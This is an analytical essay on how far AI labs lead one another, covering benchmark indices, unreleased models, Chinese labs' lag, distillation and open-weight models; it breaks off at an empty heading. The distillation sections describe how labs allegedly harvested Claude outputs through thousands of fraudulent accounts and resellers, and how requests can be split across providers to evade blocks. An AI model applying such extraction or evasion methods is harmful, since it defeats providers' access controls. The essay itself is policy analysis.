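The size of Mythos Preview's jump depends on the index. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes some of its internal tests, the model looked like six months of progress in two, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. On Epoch AI's scale, an outside estimate put it at about 161, though Todd had heard that this was probably slightly too high. Epoch's trend for that week was 159.5, so Mythos Preview was roughly on schedule for the field as a whole. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's.

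At an estimated 161, Mythos Preview would have been about 2.5 points ahead of the best public model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. Sixteen days is a surprisingly short lead in general capability for a model that caused so much alarm, although an error in the 161 estimate could change the lead by a month or two.

The largest recent lead in the table is GPT-5.5 Pro's in April, when it was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.9. If we count Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the lead shrinks to less than a point. Ranking the labs by public models would have put Anthropic about five months behind OpenAI when the two were probably about level.

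METR's time-horizon estimates don't clearly show when rivals caught up. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours, and Todd expected about 40 for Mythos Preview, based on its score on Anthropic's index. But the longest task in METR's collection takes about 30 hours, and METR estimated only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. That lower bound doesn't show how far ahead the model was, so a rival that also reached 16 hours might have caught up or might still be well behind.

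Todd thinks the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. If size explains the jump, rivals with enough compute could copy it.

Anthropic released its first public model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June. In the spring, its public models were at least two months behind its private ones, and probably more, since labs normally use a model internally before they announce it. Anthropic still holds models back. Claude Mythos 5, for example, stayed unreleased when Fable 5 came out, so nobody outside the company could evaluate it independently.

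On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three the next day over a sign error. GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time, had already scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so that test could measure almost no further improvement. The manuscripts are strong evidence that OpenAI's private models were ahead of its public ones, but they don't show by how many months.

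A chart that OpenAI published in November allows a rough estimate of how far an unreleased model is ahead of the public ones. It tracks log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so a lower number is better. Parekh read the values off the chart as about 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra in September, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and 0.73 for the unreleased model. The public models improved by 0.07 in about four months. At that pace, improving by another 0.03 would take a little under two months. At the slower pace between September and November, it would take three.

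The measure has limits, some of which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, points out. Each lab calculates perplexity on its own data, so the figures can't be compared between companies. They also leave out whatever a model gains by reasoning before it answers.

### The lead in months

At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the average lead of 2.7 points equals about 2.3 months of progress. The smallest lead since late 2024 was about half a month, when Grok 4 came close to o3-pro in July 2025, and the largest was about six and a half months, just after o1 came out.

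The lag can be much longer when measured from the date the frontier last had the follower's score. On 17 November 2025, the best model from any lab other than OpenAI was Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 146.9. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by a tenth of a point on 16 April, so the second-best lab was seven months behind. If we treat o3 and o3-pro as level with Sonnet 4.5, since their intervals overlap almost completely, the lag falls to a little over three months. Google took first place on 18 November, when it released Gemini 3 Pro.

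Between o1 and Fable 5, the top model changed 11 times and the top lab five times. In two of those five changes, Google took the lead from OpenAI and lost it within 23 days. These two are the least certain, because small leads can reverse when Epoch AI recalculates the index.

If there are only two labs and they have equal compute, a 2.3-month lead gives the leader about 62 per cent of effective capacity when costs fall 13-fold a year, and about 55 per cent when they fall 3-fold. Both shares are well below the roughly 80 per cent of the diamond market that De Beers once controlled.

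The gap between the labs' best private models is harder to estimate than the public gap. In late November 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were level on the ECI. The evidence from Mythos Preview and from OpenAI's chart suggests that each lab's best unreleased model may be two or three months ahead of its best public one, but the two labs may not be ahead by the same amount at any given moment. If one lab had an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one and the other had no better unreleased model, the first would have a three-month lead that no public score would show. The best estimate of the private gap is therefore zero, give or take at least three months. If cost falls 13-fold a year and the labs have equal compute, that uncertainty alone would put either lab's share of their combined effective capacity anywhere from about 34 to 66 per cent.

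## Judging how fast rivals catch up by their own work

A lead of two or three months gives a lab lasting power only if its rivals are slow to close it. Rivals can catch up without using the leader's models by reading published research, hiring people who worked on the leader's system, or inventing something the leader doesn't have. Knowing that a result is possible also helps them, because it shows which line of research is worth funding. Economists call knowledge that leaks from one firm to its competitors a spillover.

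### A test for whether a method narrows the gap

Many of the things that help a follower help the leader just as much. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), researcher Anson Ho builds a test on this point: a source of efficiency narrows the gap between two labs only if it gives a bigger boost to the lab with less compute.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. If a new method makes every chip twice as productive and both labs use it, they have the equivalent of 200 and 20 units, so the gap is still tenfold. If only the follower can use it, the gap falls to fivefold. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.AI, combined.

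Ho doubts that a lab with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by inventing more. Scarcity pushes small labs to look for savings, and a risky idea that fails on a small training run wastes much less compute than one that fails on a huge run. But labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with more of it can test more ideas. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs, including the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Ho puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, roughly a twofold difference after allowing for local prices.

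The evidence that followers make their own inventions is stronger than Ho's summary suggests. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, described several to a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026). He said DeepSeek found a form of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, that needs less computation, and Z.AI adopted it. He also said Moonshot built another version that handles texts of up to a million tokens, or word fragments, with far less memory. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says the new design matches models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

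But most of these savings fail Ho's test because their inventors publish them. Chan notes that American labs and chipmakers are also working on low-precision arithmetic, one of the main ways Chinese labs save compute. A published method helps followers catch up with one another more than with the leader.

### Why copying is not enough

Ho estimates that even if a lab understood a rival's new method on the day it came out, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. At its recent pace, the frontier gains about 3.5 ECI points in three months. Copying doesn't remove the need for research either, since MiniMax and Z.AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

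Ho also cites an economic study of spillovers, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. Market value is a poor stand-in for capability, and nobody has shown that the relation holds for much larger changes. If it did hold, a tenfold increase in rivals' research spending would roughly double a firm's value at most.

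Staff and ideas also flow towards the leader. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller labs such as Mistral, but many more have left academia, where they had little compute, for companies that have a lot. Ho concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

This judgement is about overtaking. A lab that overtakes no one can still stay only a few months behind the leader, and that would be enough to limit what the leader can charge or demand.

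### Three cases of catching up

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of proteins, astonished biologists at the CASP14 competition in late 2020. DeepMind at first described its design only in outline, but a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. The papers on the two systems came out on the same day, 15 July 2021. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent, against 90 for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones. Ho roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

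Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, spread faster. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. DeepSeek followed with R1 on 20 January 2025 and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Google took first place on the ECI with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March. R1 scored between o1-mini and o1, so DeepSeek was between five weeks and four months behind OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

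Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of the next five months turning a working method into a product. But OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so two weeks understates how far behind Anthropic was.

Meta and SpaceXAI had plenty of compute when they fell behind. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Grok 3, from the company now called SpaceXAI, took almost 90 times as much compute to train as R1 and scored about the same. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025. Meta then put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Elon Musk merged his AI company into SpaceX, which agreed to buy Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, for $60 billion.

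xAI and Meta were competitive again by August 2026, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored almost the same on Artificial Analysis' index as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only about a month old. Meta's new models were nearly as good as the leaders' and much cheaper.

About 16 months and a lot of money brought Meta back to the group behind the two leaders, but not level with them. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind. On the ECI data from 1 September, SpaceXAI was 6.3 points behind Anthropic and Meta was 7.3 points behind, gaps of about five and six months at the frontier's usual pace. In November, Meta's Muse Wonder was still far behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index. Companies with compute can also fall behind. Axios reports that Google lost several of its top researchers, including its chief scientist, and had setbacks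 with Gemini.

### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Chinese labs are the best test of what followers can do with less compute, but estimates of their lag range from a few weeks to a year and a half. Epoch AI compared the best American and Chinese models on the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025. The Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them, PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that are not public.

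| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

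V4 nearly matched the American models on the last three tests, which are well known and on which every model now scores highly, but it was far behind on the first three. CAISI combined all the results into a rating in which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4's.

V4 was less far behind on price. It cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a similarly capable American model that was also new, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them. A follower eight months behind in ability may therefore pay about what the leader pays today for the same work, rather than what the leader paid eight months ago. If that is common, the formula for effective capacity understates followers' strength on tasks they can do.

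The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda and notes that Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap, while CAISI shows a widening one. The choice of tests probably explains much of that difference, as it does for Moonshot's Kimi-K3, which was much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis' index than on the ECI.

*As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) cites a Stanford report among those finding that China appears to be erasing the American lead. News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Bloomberg's research arm put the average gap at 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 per cent, according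 to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), though the Chinese state owns that newspaper.

In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 points on the ECI and the best Chinese model scored 157.3, a gap of 3 per cent, or about four and a half months of progress. The percentage depends on the ECI's arbitrary zero point, but the number of months does not. A percentage gap also tends to shrink when both sides approach the top of a test, as they have in mathematics.

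In July, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng gave a wider range, estimating that China trails US AI by six to 18 months, mainly because of limited compute rather than a lack of talent (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). His estimate covers China's whole AI industry, not just its best model, so it doesn't contradict the ECI lag of about five months for Kimi-K3.

A lag of even seven or eight months is surprisingly short for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute. Suppose that each lab's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the same rate as the world's total, that better algorithms triple what a given amount of compute can do each year, and that every lab learns the algorithms at once. The leader's effective compute then grows 7.8-fold a year, and a lab with a tenth as much has what the leader had about 13 months earlier. A lag of seven or eight months implies a disadvantage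 of only three- to fourfold. Followers with a tenth of the compute must therefore get about two and a half to three times as much from each chip as the leader does, or more if they learn the algorithms late. Their own inventions can explain part of this, but so can distillation, and some Chinese labs may have more than a tenth of the leader's compute.

### Where the nine-month forecast comes from

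In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The figure comes from internal discussions among DeepSeek researchers, which Parekh relays from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. In October, the researchers put the gap at about three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if American labs stopped distillation completely. This is one lab's informed guess, and distillation may never stop completely. The estimate also starts from a smaller gap than Epoch AI's average of seven months, so it is safer to use the predicted increase of three to six months than the nine-month total.

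The Business Times reports that Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but may now need until early 2027 or later, partly because American labs have got better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if new US rules cut off its access to chips abroad.

Slower releases matter because a lab's lag grows until its next release. A lab that is five months behind on each release day has an average lag of about eight months if it releases every six months, and 11 months if it releases once a year. The gap for China as a whole would grow by less, because its labs release models at different times.

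### Chasing an old target

A lab that copies a released model is copying something its maker finished long before. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Anthropic's staff had access to some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got its first model of that class on 9 June. A lab that started copying that day and trained for three months would have matched, in September, a model that Anthropic had been using for more than six months. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1.

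This objection applies strongly to a lab that waits for each release and then imitates it. But most serious rivals are already pursuing similar ideas when the leader announces a result. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon to have copied it. Such a rival can learn from the leader's release which of its own projects to speed up.

Whether followers are catching up again depends on which index is used. Since sometime between August and October 2025, the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than the American ones on Artificial Analysis' index. The essay offers several explanations, including that followers can learn from the frontier which directions to pursue and that labs can train directly for the skills this index rewards. It also compared only the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, which may have been lucky.

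According to the essay, Anthropic gains 25 points a year on the ECI, Z.AI 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Anthropic's figure includes an estimated score for Mythos Preview and falls to 18.1 without it. At these rates, Z.AI would need more than two and a half years to close a five-point gap with OpenAI, and no Chinese lab would catch Anthropic.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the leader slowed down, for example to make its systems safer. They separate capabilities that Chinese labs build from their own chips, talent and data from those that depend on the United States, for example through distillation, smuggled chips and returning staff. A follower that relied on its own resources would keep improving and would eventually pass a leader that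 had paused. A follower that depended on the leader's models would get little further than the leader's last release. Either kind could stay seven months behind while the leader kept improving, so past lags don't show which kind the Chinese labs are.

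## Judging how much distillation closes the gap

A follower that depends on the leader's models would stall soon after the leader paused, and distillation is the most direct form of that dependence. Distillation also meets Ho's criterion for narrowing a gap, because a lab with the best model on the market has no better model to copy.

### From prompts to a trained student

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described distillation in 2015 as training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to every possible output. Companies that sell access to their models mostly return finished text, so followers now train on that text instead. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, "synthetic data" would be a better name for the practice.

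A lab writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as finding bugs in a program. It sends them to the teacher model and collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then discards duplicates and wrong answers, for instance by running the corrected programs, and trains its own model to predict the remaining text one token at a time. This student model may also pick up some of the teacher's dispositions.

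Labs can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. This helps most on long tasks, such as converting a whole program to another programming language, where only a capable model can judge the result.

Without a teacher model, a lab has to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and training reinforces whatever worked. Suppose a weak model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 5,000 tokens. It has to generate about 5 million tokens for each solution the lab can train on. A teacher that succeeds half the time runs on someone else's chips and needs about 10,000 tokens.

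A student model trained on such solutions succeeds more often, so it then learns faster from its own attempts. Epoch AI notes that it still needs to learn from those attempts, because imitation alone rarely teaches a model to reason well across many kinds of task.

### What students gain in experiments

DeepSeek trained several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on outputs from its own R1 model. The training data was about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. The table gives scores on AIME and MATH, which are competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token.

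| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

No student matched R1 on any test. The 7-billion-parameter student scored almost as high as R1 on MATH but about 30 per cent lower on the other two tests. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter student kept about half of R1's margin above that level, and the smallest student kept less than a fifth.

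Epoch AI estimated that a lab without R1 would have needed several times more compute to match the student models' scores on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times more to match their scores on MATH. These estimates differ so much that neither is a safe guide to general ability.

There is little broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI guesses from examples like these that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold.

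How much a student model learns also depends on how much of the teacher's output it is trained on. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on outputs from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student scored under 1 per cent before training, 3 per cent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on the teachers' reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11 per cent after training on answers alone and 12 to 16 per cent after training on reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full text but generally more than answers alone.

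*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found another limit when it tested a method in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher corrects them. Students became more reliable, but mostly on problems they could already solve some of the time. After training, a student's success rate with one attempt never exceeded its rate with many attempts before training. The students were tiny, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model with trillions.

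A student model could in principle become more reliable than its teacher if the lab can check the teacher's answers and train only on the correct ones. The lab could also improve the student further through its own reinforcement learning, but that extra gain would come from the lab's own work and compute.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of training on Claude's outputs without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly got access through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once.

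The token counts below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange. Epoch AI used the same rate when it estimated that MiniMax might have drawn 100 billion tokens from at least 10 million exchanges.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
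| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used to teach the Qwen models. But the amount of data is a poor measure of how much it helps, because a grade only a few tokens long can steer a long stretch of training.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

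None of the three labs had responded when TechInformed published its account. In July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded to later accusations, saying that they lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had already accused. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build models, and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of the data it copied. None of the six answered the outlet's questions. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA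 Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the charges the next day, calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

Large-scale copying very probably happened. Anthropic competes with these labs and outsiders can't inspect its logs, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and the agencies specify which firm targeted which models. Anthropic's logs can't show how much the copying helped.

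### Whether it is theft

CNAS defines adversarial distillation as distillation through unauthorised access, such as using false identities or evading geographic blocks, for the benefit of a foreign adversary. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) answers that the technique is standard and that Americans use it too. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were both trained on outputs from GPT models. The article also notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and that no court has clearly decided whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes its rights.

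Both can be right, since a lab can use an ordinary method through fraudulent accounts. The American examples differ in how the labs got access. The US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026), but Moonshot had published K2.5 for anyone to run.

The Fudan article's more useful argument is that copying a model's outputs doesn't transfer its internal design, and that DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanism came from its own research. Yet the article also concedes, though a Chinese source has little reason to, that American restrictions could suddenly raise costs in the late stages of training and leave Chinese labs short of good synthetic data.

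### How many months it is worth

Nobody has directly measured the gain from distillation. CNAS says a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It infers a large benefit because skilled firms in a fierce market choose to distill. But copying is cheap enough that a gain of a few weeks could repay the cost. At the price Fortune gives for Claude Fable, $50 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost about $5 million.

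The blog post *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) takes the opposite view to the American agencies. It argues that frontier outputs give a model a good start in reasoning, but that they are not the main source of Chinese progress and that losing them would not do massive harm.

If labs' effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year, as in the earlier example, Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving amounts to several months of progress. A twofold saving is worth about four months, a threefold saving about six and a sixfold saving about ten. The DeepSeek researchers who expected the gap to widen by three to six months without distillation were in effect assuming a saving of 1.7- to 2.8-fold, at the low end of Epoch AI's guess.

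Distillation probably shortens a follower's lag by three to six months, on the best available estimate. On the assumptions above, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about 13 months. Chinese labs trail by seven or eight, so distillation could explain between half and all of the difference. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 13-fold a year, a follower that lost access to distillation would need 1.9 to 3.6 times as much compute to match the leader as it does now.

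Some politicians assume distillation saves much more. Representative Pat Harrigan told CyberScoop (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026) that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending. That would be a 10- to 20-fold saving, and Epoch AI found savings that large only on narrow tests.

Moonshot's Kimi-K3 is a useful check on the bigger claims. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, according to CyberScoop. But Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and users couldn't get Fable for part of that time. Epoch AI allows about three months for a large training run, so Fable could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training. China's commerce ministry also cites the short interval in its defence.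 But the short interval doesn't rule out earlier copying, and the American agencies date Moonshot's campaigns against Claude and GPT to mid-2025.

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5 in Moonshot's own benchmarks. K3 scored below GPT-5.5 on the ECI, which covers more kinds of tests. Moonshot admitted a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

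Distillation tends to produce this pattern because a lab can only copy the skills it thinks to ask about. OpenAI's mini models often do worse than their teachers on tasks that need broad knowledge, even though OpenAI has full access to both. But CNAS points out that a lab with few chips might also choose to focus on the most useful skills, and its scores would show the same pattern.

### Attempts to stop it

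American labs have begun to work together against distillation. According to Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. Like cartels, they have trouble keeping outsiders out. A follower can split its requests among several companies so that each sees only a fragment, and it can switch to another when one blocks it. CNAS says that uncertainty about antitrust law slows the sharing, and that xAI was not a member of the forum in June.

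On 23 April Kratsios issued a White House memorandum that accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he promised to share intelligence with American labs, help them build defences, and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable.

A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish distillers. Congress had still not passed it in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to do so. Harrigan's AI Cyber Defense Act, announced in October, would only have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first.

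Sanctions have not followed either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not sanctioned any Chinese lab for distillation by putting it on the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign firms. CNAS doubts that a listing alone would do much, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat remote use of a model as an export.

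The labs' own defences have changed more. Anthropic passes suspected distillation requests for Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to WinBuzzer (2026), it did this silently until users objected, then apologised and made the switch visible. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further change that stops customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation in ways that can expose Claude's hidden reasoning. This change first applied to accounts opened from 31 August and now covers every account using Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API.

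Blocking distillation on short problems works only if it is nearly complete. If Anthropic had stopped 96 per cent of the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken, the other 4 billion would still have equalled the number used in DeepSeek's whole Qwen experiment. Long agent tasks are easier to protect. CNAS mentions problems that take 10 million tokens to solve, and 4 billion tokens would cover only 400 of them.

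There is little sign so far that followers have slowed. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was still warning in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. The clearest sign of a slowdown is the delay to Z.AI's next flagship, which came to light in November, but a chip shortage could have caused much of the delay.

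### When the leader withholds its best model

A follower can't train on the answers of a model it can't access. If it stays five months behind the best public model, and the leader has a private model three months ahead of that one, the follower is eight months behind the leader's best model.

If the leader stopped selling its strong models altogether, the lag of a follower with a tenth of its compute would gradually grow from seven or eight months towards 13 months, the lag the follower could maintain with its own resources. The lag would then stop growing, provided the follower's compute and methods kept improving as fast as the leader's. The newsletter Interconnected expects only a temporary setback for Chinese labs. It expects the independent labs to fare worst, because large technology companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

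Withholding also costs the leader the revenue that pays for its chips, and it fails if only one lab does it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so followers soon had a public model of about the same ability to distill from. Every lab near the frontier would have to withhold its best model, and each would gain customers by releasing it instead.

Open-weight models can also serve as teachers, and nobody can block access to them. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best of them are now strong enough to reduce the need for Claude or GPT. A lab that distills from them can catch up with the open-weight leaders, but it still needs a closed teacher or its own research to get any closer to the closed frontier.

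## Judging how far open-weight models limit any leader

Besides being used to train other models, open-weight models compete with the leader for users, and they limit it in a way that a closed rival cannot. A closed rival could raise its prices when the leader does, turn away the same customers, join a bloc with the leader or go out of business. If the developer of an open-weight model did any of these things, any government, company or person with a copy of the weights and enough chips could still run the model.

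According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or improve the safeguards. Users can often remove the remaining safeguards. The same loss of control also benefits users, who can keep their data on their own machines and build on a model that no supplier can change or discontinue. In the dominant-firm formula, these benefits make the fringe quicker to expand when the leader raises its price.

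A published model doesn't improve by itself. If every developer stopped publishing models, today's open models would stay in use, but the leader would pull further ahead of them with each new release. How much open models limit the leader therefore depends on how far behind they are and on whether developers keep publishing better ones.

### Counting the days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as each major open-weight model and the day that open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time, unlike the company's Intelligence Index.

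| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind on that date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September. Moonshot published the weights 64 days later. By 3 December, with no better open model out, the lag was 93 days. Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November raised the frontier to 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, but did not affect the lag, which would also have been 93 days if Fable 5.2 had been only slightly better than its predecessor.

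The lag also depends on whether customers need the weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so customers willing to rent it got Fable 5.1's level after 52 days. Those who needed the weights waited another 12 days.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 reached that level on 9 June, so Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December. That lag is about three months longer than K3.1 Pro's.

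### Why the estimates differ

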